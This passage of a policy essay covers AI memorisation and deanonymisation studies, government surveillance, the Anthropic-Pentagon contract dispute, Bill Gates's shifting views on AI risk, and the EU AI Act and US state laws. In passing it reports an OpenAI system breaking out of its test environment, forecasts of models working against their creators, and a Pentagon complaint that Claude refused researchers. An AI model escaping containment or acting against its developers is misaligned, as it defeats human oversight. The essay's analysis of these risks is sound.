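Companies have since added safeguards, but these do not always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Two reproduced 77 and 70 percent of the first Harry Potter novel when the researchers simply asked them to continue the text. Most attempts to extract the eleven copyrighted books in the study recovered 10 percent or less of the book.

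The result is about novels and probably overstates the danger to private people, because models memorise best the text that appears often in their training data. Many websites quote Harry Potter, whereas a patient's address may appear on only one page. Ahmed and colleagues still show that a company cannot promise its model will never repeat what it learned, so training a model on medical files or private messages is risky.

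### What a model can guess

People may reveal their age or income in what they write online without ever stating it. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) gave language models the public comments of individual users of Reddit, a discussion site, and asked the models to guess traits such as age, income and place of residence. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that suggests Melbourne. Across 520 users, GPT-4's first guess agreed about 85 percent of the time with the judgment of people who had read the same comments with more time and more help. The researchers had no confirmed facts about the users against which to check either set of guesses.

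Companies train chatbots to decline some of these guesses, but this offers limited protection because much simpler software has no such training. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used such software to turn Reddit comments into lists of numbers and look for patterns that went with gender, country of origin or personality type. The software often beat a naive guess, though the results varied greatly between Reddit communities and between traits. Guessing traits is a much weaker ability than identifying an individual, and the paper infers that larger models could do more but does not test them. Still, a company that wanted rough guesses about thousands of customers could use this kind of software instead of a chatbot.

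### What it costs to put a name to an account

Suppose a nurse writes about her hospital under an invented name. Her manager could always have hired an investigator to identify her from her posts, but few managers would have paid for it. Lermen and colleagues at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and a research training programme tested whether an AI agent could do the investigator's job.

To avoid exposing people who were really anonymous, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had posted links to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person based on their writing and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

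The researchers also tried the method on 33 scientists, using interviews about their work that Anthropic had published with some details removed. In three larger tests, a series of models searched a fixed pool of profiles for the one that belonged to the person being identified.

| Test | People to find | Share found | Share of guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches the web for Hacker News users | 338 | 67% | 90% |
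| Agent searches the web for interviewed scientists | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match earlier and later Reddit comments, with a one-year gap, among 10,000 profiles | 5,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Match comments in different Reddit film forums among 9,781 users | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |

The LinkedIn test most clearly measures how much language models add. An adaptation of the older Netflix method found 0.1 percent of the accounts at the same level of accuracy. Using a model's numerical summaries to find similar profiles raised this to 4.4 percent, and having models compare the closest candidates raised it to 45 percent. Most of the gain came from the comparison, which used to need a person's judgment.

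The overall result of the film test understates the risk to users who wrote a lot. When the researchers accepted one wrong guess in ten, they identified 3 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A nurse who posts once about her ward is fairly safe, but she is much less so if she posts every week for years.

Lermen and colleagues concede that the Hacker News results probably overstate the success rate against people who are trying to hide, since everyone in the sample had chosen to link their account to a real identity. The scientists are a more realistic case, but the researchers had no confirmed identities to check those matches against and had to judge them themselves. The three matching tests in the table also relied on the assumption that the right profile was in the pool. Someone searching for the nurse's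 second account may be looking for one that doesn't exist, in which case any match would be wrong.

The study shows that AI can cut the price of a skilled investigator's work to a few dollars, not that it finds clues the investigator would miss. The lower price matters because the expense was what protected most people. It also exposes old writing. Someone who wrote freely in 2012, when nobody would have bothered to trace her, cannot take back the copies that others have kept, and a better model can read them in 2030. Lermen and colleagues note that the only reliable protection for anonymous tables of data was never to publish them. To protect ordinary writing the same way, people would have to stop posting on forums.

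### Surveillance without staff

Governments have faced the same limit on a larger scale. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and even more informants to watch a population of 16 million. Few states could afford that. At the prices in the Hacker News experiment, a government could try to identify the people behind a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million.

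The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court held that police usually need one to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant, on the theory that a purchase is not a search. The House passed a bill to stop this in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Supporters of the purchases say they yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, according to The Spokesman-Review. Critics answer that the data include Americans who are not suspected of anything.

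The federal government is also combining its own files. An executive order of March 2025 told agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, wrote in an essay on his congressional website that the government had commissioned Palantir, a data-analysis company, to unify every federal database. If he is right, the result would resemble the national data centre that Congress rejected in the 1960s, but hold far more personal detail.

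It is still unclear whether AI surveillance is a new kind of harm or more of an old one. On one view, language models only continue a trend, since brokers and agencies combined records by computer long before these models existed. American courts have also long recognised that combining records matters for privacy. In 1989 the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record even though the separate entries were public in courthouses around the country. The Court cited their "practical obscurity", meaning that they were so hard to gather that most people never would.

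The case that the harm is new is stronger when one considers that surveillance staff could object to their work. Older software could sort phone records, but people had to read the messages, decide which ones mattered and write the reports, and some of them objected. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed its mass collection of phone records in 2013 because he had seen it from the inside. A government that needs fewer people to watch a population also has fewer people who might refuse or tell a newspaper. The change is incomplete because officers would still have to make arrests, but surveillance can frighten people into silence without many arrests.

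An agency that named 100,000 account holders with the 90 percent accuracy of the Hacker News test would misidentify about 10,000 of them. There is no public evidence that the US government has done this, and the experiments involved far smaller groups.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the question became part of a contract dispute. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

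Anthropic said in its statement that it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but objected that the word "lawful" rules out little domestic surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

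The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon had another reason to refuse the exception. It told a court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an active operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government pointed to one agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had said its terms of use did not allow. The Pentagon's position can also be defended on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a supplier's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and claimed an exception only for a narrow set of cases.

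On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. The declarations barred its products from Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one of the declarations. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

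The courts applied different definitions. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will interfere with a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

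Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

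Neither ruling decides whether the government may use AI to analyse the data it buys. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle that question, and the Pentagon has other suppliers. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out the use of purchased data. Contract terms are a poor substitute for a statute because they bind only the company that insists on them. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools when they take over Congress, Lau and colleagues report, but an investigation would not change the law.

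A model that replaces human staff but refuses some orders would restore a little of the check that reluctant employees used to provide. In this case, the appeals court accepted the same capacity to refuse as grounds for keeping Claude out of military contracts. Both views can be right, since a refusal that protects citizens from surveillance could endanger soldiers in battle. That is a good reason for Congress, rather than the company training the model, to decide which orders are off limits.

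### Solved, or lived with

Some earlier privacy problems got workable remedies. Americans can see and correct their credit reports and many of the files that federal agencies keep on them. In both cases a known organisation holds a record, and the law gives the person it describes enforceable rights. Where people could not identify a record keeper, they mostly adapted, first to strangers' cameras and later to websites that tracked them.

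A defender of Sherman's view could say that adapting was sensible, because the snapshots that alarmed Warren and Brandeis turned out to be mostly harmless and few people would give up cameras or the internet to get their old privacy back. Even so, past adaptation is weak evidence that people can live with what comes next, because the old problems were tolerable partly because of obstacles that AI now removes. People adapted to cameras that could not tell a stranger who they were. Face-recognition software has since changed that, while the right to take photographs in the street has hardly changed. People also accepted that brokers held scattered facts about them when combining those facts took effort.

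The familiarity claim is stronger when applied to remedies. Two of the principles from 1973, that record systems should not be secret and that data should not serve a new purpose without consent, would restrict much of what agencies and brokers now do. The principles apply less well to guesses. A woman who never told anyone about her illness has no record to correct, and a guess that she is ill may be accurate. Quinlan reports that some states have recently amended their laws to include limits on inferring sensitive facts. Congress could draw on the 1973 principles and these state laws, but it has not passed a general privacy law in the 26 years since the FTC asked for one.

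The best defence of Sherman's ranking, that people can usually undo a present harm, also applies poorly to privacy. If the nurse loses her job because her manager learns she wrote the posts, a court may reinstate her, but the manager will still know she wrote them.

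## Bill Gates and the argument from earlier technologies

Sherman mentioned in passing to the House that people had faced such harms before. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, based an essay on that idea in July 2023 and took back much of it three years later.

### "We've done it before"

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (2023), Gates argued that AI would cause serious problems but that people had controlled dangerous inventions before. His main example was the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and governments responded with speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and drink-driving laws instead of a ban. He compared AI in 2023 to cars before seat belts.

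The essay covers five worries: deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and students who let AI do their writing. Gates gave a precedent for most of them. Email users had learned to distrust messages from people claiming to be Nigerian princes, so people could learn to distrust fake videos. Office workers had adapted to word processors, and some maths teachers had welcomed the pocket calculator. Lawmakers had tailored fraud laws to the internet and could adapt other old laws to AI. But Gates gave no precedent for bias, the worry closest to a wrongly refused loan. He hoped developers could teach models to correct for their assumptions, as people can when they notice that they picture every doctor as a man.

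Gates deliberately left out AI that can learn any subject or task. He wrote that it might come in "a decade or a century" and that thinking about its risks should not come at the expense of the immediate ones. He therefore made the familiarity claim and the priority claim but left the timing open. In an earlier essay that year, which BroBible quoted, he called the problem of AI running out of control "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances.

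The omission limits how much reassurance readers can take from the essay. Its precedents apply to AI that people use for particular purposes, and Gates never claimed that speed limits and seat belts showed how to manage a system with its own goals.

### The essay of August 2026

Gates's next major essay on the risks, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), is much more pessimistic. It describes three main dangers: AI will permanently eliminate many jobs, help people with little skill do great harm, and replace human relationships, particularly for children.

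In an abridged version, *Guest essay*, Gates calls analogies with past innovations "misleading". He argues that Americans moved from farms to offices over several generations and that the new jobs required human thought, which AI can replace. He also expects competition to speed up adoption. In extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he argues that once one company uses AI and robots to cut its prices, its rivals have to follow or lose business to start-ups that will.

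His view had been changing for some time. In January 2026 he wrote that AI would not level off before it exceeded human abilities, though he was still optimistic overall, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. By August he was telling GeekWire that the industry was crossing five thresholds it had once considered reasons to stop and think: easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, large job losses, and loss of control.

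The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carries a New York Times interview, reports that technology has stunned Gates three times. The first was in 1980, when he saw a computer screen that people could operate with pictures and menus instead of typed commands. The second was OpenAI's 2022 demonstration of what became ChatGPT. The third was this year, when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was in some ways a better programmer than he was.

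Gates is a good judge of computer code, so his surprise at Claude Code deserves some weight. His evidence on loss of control is weaker. He told GeekWire that he had expected it "many years from now" but that "we're seeing lack of control". To support this, he cited a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who said that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against their creators. That is an expert's forecast, so it does not show that control is already being lost. The essay makes only the more modest claim that AI systems occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend.

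In *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future* (2026), Mark Mills objects that the people who invent the future are generally bad at predicting it. If he is right, that also weakens the 2023 essay in which Gates predicted that AI would affect work about as much as the personal computer had.

### The institutions he wants

Gates asks each country to create a body that can set priorities across government departments, because a labour ministry may not understand weapons and a competition regulator may not understand harms to children. He also wants a new international organisation that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He argues that the countries that host the leading developers should start meeting now because creating these institutions will take years.

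Gates's most specific proposal is that governments require monitoring of every model, including free ones, that can design new molecules, because such a model could help someone engineer a disease. The rule would also prevent anyone from copying a model and removing the monitoring. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government only asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the order forbids turning this request into a licence requirement. Gates told GeekWire that he could not see what threshold the tests would check or what would happen if a model crossed it.

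On jobs, Gates also proposes that governments tax robots and the use of AI, and that societies reserve some work for people even when machines could do it. In 2023 he thought the demand for teachers and carers would never go away, but he now thinks some jobs will need protection.

### Which premises changed

| Premise | July 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier technologies show how AI will affect work | Yes; the change will be about as big as the personal computer | No; the comparison misleads people |
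| Loss of control is a separate, later subject | Yes, with no date given | No; the first signs have appeared |
| Defenders can keep up with attackers by using AI | Cautiously hopeful | Attackers are gaining new powers faster than defenders can fix weaknesses |
| Existing institutions can adapt | Largely, with some new laws and perhaps a global body | No; countries need new national and international bodies |
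| Slowing AI down is a bad idea | Yes, because criminals would carry on | He would probably support a credible global plan but does not expect one |
| AI can do great good in health, farming and education | Yes | Yes |

Gates's position on slowing AI down has changed less than it appears. In 2023 he objected that a pause would bind only the people who obeyed it. A global, credible plan would answer that objection. He also has more reason to want one now that he believes, as he told Axios in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), that "the bad stuff is imminent".

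Gates did not reverse his ranking either. Much of the essay is about jobs, as Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI* notes, and comparatively little is about loss of control. But he moved the boundary between near-term and later risks, and now counts loss of control among the problems that have begun to arrive. Bias is no longer on his list of main dangers. He mentions loan applications in 2026 because AI may take over the work of the people who assess them.

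In 2023 Gates treated precedent as a reason to expect a good outcome. In 2026 he rejects that reason but still uses precedent, only to find models for new institutions. This makes sense, because an inspection system can be worth copying even if nobody knows whether the copy will work.

### AI as a normal technology

The most careful version of the argument Gates abandoned is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They accept that AI may transform society, but expect the change to take decades and people to remain in control.

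Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow by separating the invention of a method from its *diffusion*, the process by which organisations rebuild their work around it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, after owners had learned to put small motors on individual machines and rearranged their buildings and staff to suit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet the same obstacles, and stricter ones where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

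If diffusion is slow, regulators have time to watch and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on *resilience*, which means limiting the damage from whatever goes wrong and recovering quickly. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which would restrict who can build or obtain powerful models. A model that helps write an email can't detect whether the email is part of a fraud, so they would put the defence in spam filters and bank checks. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same failure. Although they call AI "normal", they still recommend government action, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more public expertise.

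They are sceptical about loss of control for a similar reason. They argue that a company would not put an AI system in charge of something important until it had proved reliable on smaller tasks, and that engineers already know how to limit a machine's permissions, monitor it and cut its power.

Critics replied that people had taken up chatbots faster than almost any earlier product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that trying a free website is easy, so it is weak evidence of how deeply anyone relies on it. They added that a normal technology can still have effects that nobody predicts, as social media did.

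Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor made a more important concession in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect AI to overtake people within years. The paper says that AI would stop being a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of general AI in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but their concession means the history of earlier technologies can't settle the dispute by itself, since the comparison with electricity holds only if AI stays within certain limits.

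Gates and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more about reliability than about history. Gates agrees that the biggest change for workers will come only when AI can do a job almost without error. He thinks developers are fixing the errors quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect each high-stakes use to need its own long period of testing. Measurements of how AI performs at work, unlike the history of the electric motor, could show who is right.

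Slow diffusion also protects people only from harms that depend on ordinary customers adopting AI. A criminal can use a model to find flaws in a bank's software without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator. The OpenAI system that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 had no customers.

### Choosing the comparison

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a simpler form of the argument in September 2026, when he advised the country to handle AI as it had handled past technologies. Whether this advice supports light regulation depends on which technology is taken as the precedent. Congress mostly left the commercial internet alone, but in 1938 it required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, after a drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid had killed more than 100 Americans the year before. Anyone who takes medicines as the precedent would have to support something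 close to the compulsory checks that Gates wants.

Even the car is an awkward example. A car first killed a pedestrian in the United States in 1899, but Congress didn't pass a national vehicle-safety law until 1966, and no state required drivers to wear seat belts until New York did so in 1984. The death rate per mile has fallen by more than 90 percent since the early 1920s, but crashes still kill more than 35,000 Americans a year. The rules seem to have worked, though slowly, and the public seems to have accepted many deaths in return for being able to drive.

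Gates's account of the car also leaves out leaded petrol. Refiners began adding lead in 1923, and within two years several workers who handled the additive had died of poisoning. The United States did not completely ban leaded fuel for road vehicles until 1996. Lead permanently damages children's brains, but no parent could see it happen or trace it to a particular car. People remember seat belts as a success partly because crashes are easy to see. The harm from a lending model that refuses slightly too many people from one group is more like the harm from lead, because each refusal looks ordinary.

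Gates had already mentioned in 2023 that the decline of manufacturing hurt American workers, and he wanted governments to avoid repeating that harm. By 2026 he was citing research that links factory closures to opioid deaths and asking readers to imagine the same pressure on office workers. He was drawing on the same history, but he had come to think that the worst case was the relevant one.

People forget false alarms as well as failures. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms because they feared creating new diseases. They resumed the next year under safety rules, and the epidemics never came. The episode is a precedent for a short pause that did little harm, though an optimist can also call it a panic over nothing. Gates did not mention it when he argued against a pause on AI in 2023.

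The two harms in Sherman's speech don't settle the question either, because fair-lending law reduced discrimination in mortgages, while people mostly adapted to their loss of privacy.

### When nobody can learn from the accident

Most of the successes in these stories came from trial and error. Aviation is the best example. A crash kills at most a few hundred people, investigators recover the flight recorder, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type until engineers have fixed the fault. This works because the damage is limited, investigators can find the cause, and the aircraft changes little during the investigation. But AI companies replace their models within months, and millions of people may use the same flawed model.

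Trial and error fails completely if the first serious accident is irreversible. A past without such an accident is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Gates credited the nuclear nonproliferation regime with preventing all-out nuclear war. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. Suppose the chance of such a war had been 1 percent in each of the 77 years to 2026. The chance of getting through all of them would be

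0.99^77 ≈ 0.46

A world running that risk would therefore have had nearly an even chance of the peaceful record Gates described. The regime may well have lowered the risk, but no one can tell from the record alone whether the system was safe or just lucky. If the war had happened, few people would have survived to record the regime's failure.

Resilience has the same limit, because people can recover only if they still control enough of their institutions to do so. Backup systems and quick repairs are the right answer to a cyberattack on a hospital, and probably to most AI failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore strongest for the near harms and for brief losses of control. For a permanent loss of control, their case depends on the claim that people would notice the danger and stop it first.

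The ozone layer, which Gates added to his list of models in 2026, is a better precedent for that kind of danger than the car. Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans in 1978, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Although they acted before the worst harm to people had occurred, the hole will not close until about the 2060s. They also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Few companies made the gases, substitutes were nearly available, and instruments could measure how much ozone was left, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure how close an AI model is to escaping control.

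## Laws that divide the two: the EU AI Act and the American states

Legislators who write rules for the most capable AI models rely on a rough proxy, the amount of computing used to train the model. Their rules on present harms depend on what a business uses its software for. The European Union put both kinds of rules in one law, while American states have mostly passed separate laws for each. Both European and American lawmakers have delayed or weakened rules on automated lending decisions, and rules on catastrophic risk have taken effect sooner.

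### Two parts of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud.

Most of the duties fall on the company that develops the software. Under Articles 9 to 15, the developer must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, and make sure a person can oversee and override the system. For credit scoring, the developer certifies its own compliance, so no outside body has to check the model before a lender uses it.

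The lender has duties too. Before first using the system, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights (Article 27). It must tell applicants it is using the system (Article 26), and applicants it refuses can ask it to explain the system's role in the decision (Article 86).

Articles 51 to 55 deal with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. All their developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for free, open models. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the word fragments in its training text. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on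 about 15.6 trillion fragments:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is therefore nearly four times the European threshold but well below the 10²⁶ operations that American frontier laws use. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a larger one can argue that it poses none.

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by simulated attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model from theft. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for state legislators, points out that testing is difficult because these models often have no clearly defined purpose, which makes it hard to anticipate how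 people will misuse them.

Both parts of the Act set the same maximum fine, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Articles 99 and 101). A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million over its credit-scoring system. National authorities enforce the credit-scoring rules, usually through the regulator that already supervises the bank, and the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

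The Act doesn't divide harms by date, or cleanly by type. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, and its preamble lists discrimination alongside weapons and models that copy themselves. But the code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, so in practice the Act's rules on general-purpose models focus more on catastrophic risk than the definition suggests.

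A single product can come under both parts. If a bank builds a tool for assessing loan applications on a large chatbot model, the model's developer must address the systemic risks. The bank takes on a developer's duties for credit scoring because it has given the model a high-risk purpose (Article 25).

### Why the credit rules start later

The two parts were supposed to come into operation within a year of each other, but the EU has since moved them further apart.

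| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties for credit scoring and other uses in Annex III (originally August 2026) |
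| August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts (originally August 2027) |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act that took effect in late July 2026, days before the credit-scoring duties were due to begin. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said companies could not reasonably comply yet. European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards that would explain what the Act's general requirements mean in practice, and some governments had not yet chosen authorities to enforce those requirements. The Commission also wanted to reduce the cost of regulation for European businesses.

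The missing standards justify only part of the delay. A developer can't easily prove that a model is accurate enough when nobody has specified how to measure accuracy. But a lender doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant that software scored her, and that duty also moved to December 2027.

More than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider package, which also proposed looser data-protection rules, a historic rollback of digital rights. The delay will have effects beyond 2027 because, under Article 111, a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design. A lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without having to meet the new requirements.

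European borrowers have some protection in the meantime. EU data-protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 the court added that people can ask for an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. These rulings help an individual challenge a refusal, but they don't require the lender to check whether its model refuses one group unusually often. The delayed duties on data and bias are meant to require that check.

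Although the Omnibus sets back some rules on present harms, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, from December 2026.

The general-purpose rules were also easier to put into effect, because they apply to a small number of companies in one industry and independent experts had finished the code of practice by the time the duties began. The high-risk rules apply to schools, banks, employers and police forces, among others, and one set of standards has to work for all of them. Some of the gap between the two timetables may therefore be due to how much work the rules needed rather than which harms politicians cared about more.

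### Colorado swaps prevention for explanation

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. SB 24-205 required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in lending, housing, jobs and other important decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, noting that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent. Whether to hold companies liable for unintended discrimination, known as disparate impact, has since become the main dispute over federal credit law.

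The law never took effect. Amid criticism from industry, legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026, as *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) described as having broad bipartisan support.

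The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It mostly gives people information and a chance to object. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an applicant whose loan a lender refuses with the help of automated software has these rights:

- The lender must give notice that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
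- Within 30 days of the refusal, it must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language.
- She can ask where the lender got her data and have factual mistakes corrected.
- She can ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The definition of human review is fairly demanding. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must consider the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. This would restore some of the chance to appeal to a person that Sherman thought tenants had lost to screening programs. But a lender can decline the review if it would cost too much, and the law doesn't set a threshold.

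The correction right has a similar limit. The applicant can have a mistaken entry fixed, but she can't demand that the lender correct the score itself, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores. The law also doesn't require anyone to compare the lender's decisions across groups, so a proxy such as a postcode could go unnoticed.

The new law leaves Colorado's existing discrimination laws in place, and a lender cannot use the software as an excuse. Courts must divide the blame between the lender and the software company according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other. But the law excludes advertising from the decisions it covers, so it would not address what fair-housing groups call digital redlining.

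Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be fixed, the company generally gets 60 days to fix it before the state can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need the equivalent of 0.4 employees. That is very little for a law that covers lending, insurance, housing, education and jobs.

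The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay it.

### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislators considered present harms first. *Understanding AI* (2024), the background paper for the Assembly privacy committee's introductory hearing on AI in February 2024, asked in its opening whether companies would sell people's data without consent and whether developers had trained decision tools on unbiased data. In a May 2025 paper, the committee gave decision tools and frontier models a long section each, and contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of decision tools with frontier risks that were "for the moment, speculative and remote" but might be catastrophic.

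"Remote" here seems to mean unproven more than distant in time, because the same paper reported that many developers expected superhuman AI soon. It did not conclude that legislators should wait. It described what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may waste effort on the wrong measures, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

The legislature had already faced this choice with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down promptly, and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

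Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In effect, he faulted a law on catastrophic risk for not sorting AI by its use, which is how the EU identifies high-risk systems such as credit scoring. A lender's small model could make critical decisions using sensitive data while posing no risk of a catastrophe.

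A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has since added its own law on catastrophic risk, SB 315. The main laws in the other three states compare as follows.

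| Law | Harm covered | Whom it binds | Main duty | Start | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Algorithmic discrimination, including in lending | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Never; repealed in May 2026 | Attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Unexplained or mistaken decisions, including in lending | Developers and users of software that materially influences such decisions | Explain refusals, correct data, offer human review | January 2027 | Attorney general |
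| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Developers of the largest, most expensive models | Avoid unreasonable risk; be able to shut models down | Never; vetoed in September 2024 | Attorney general, with a new state agency |
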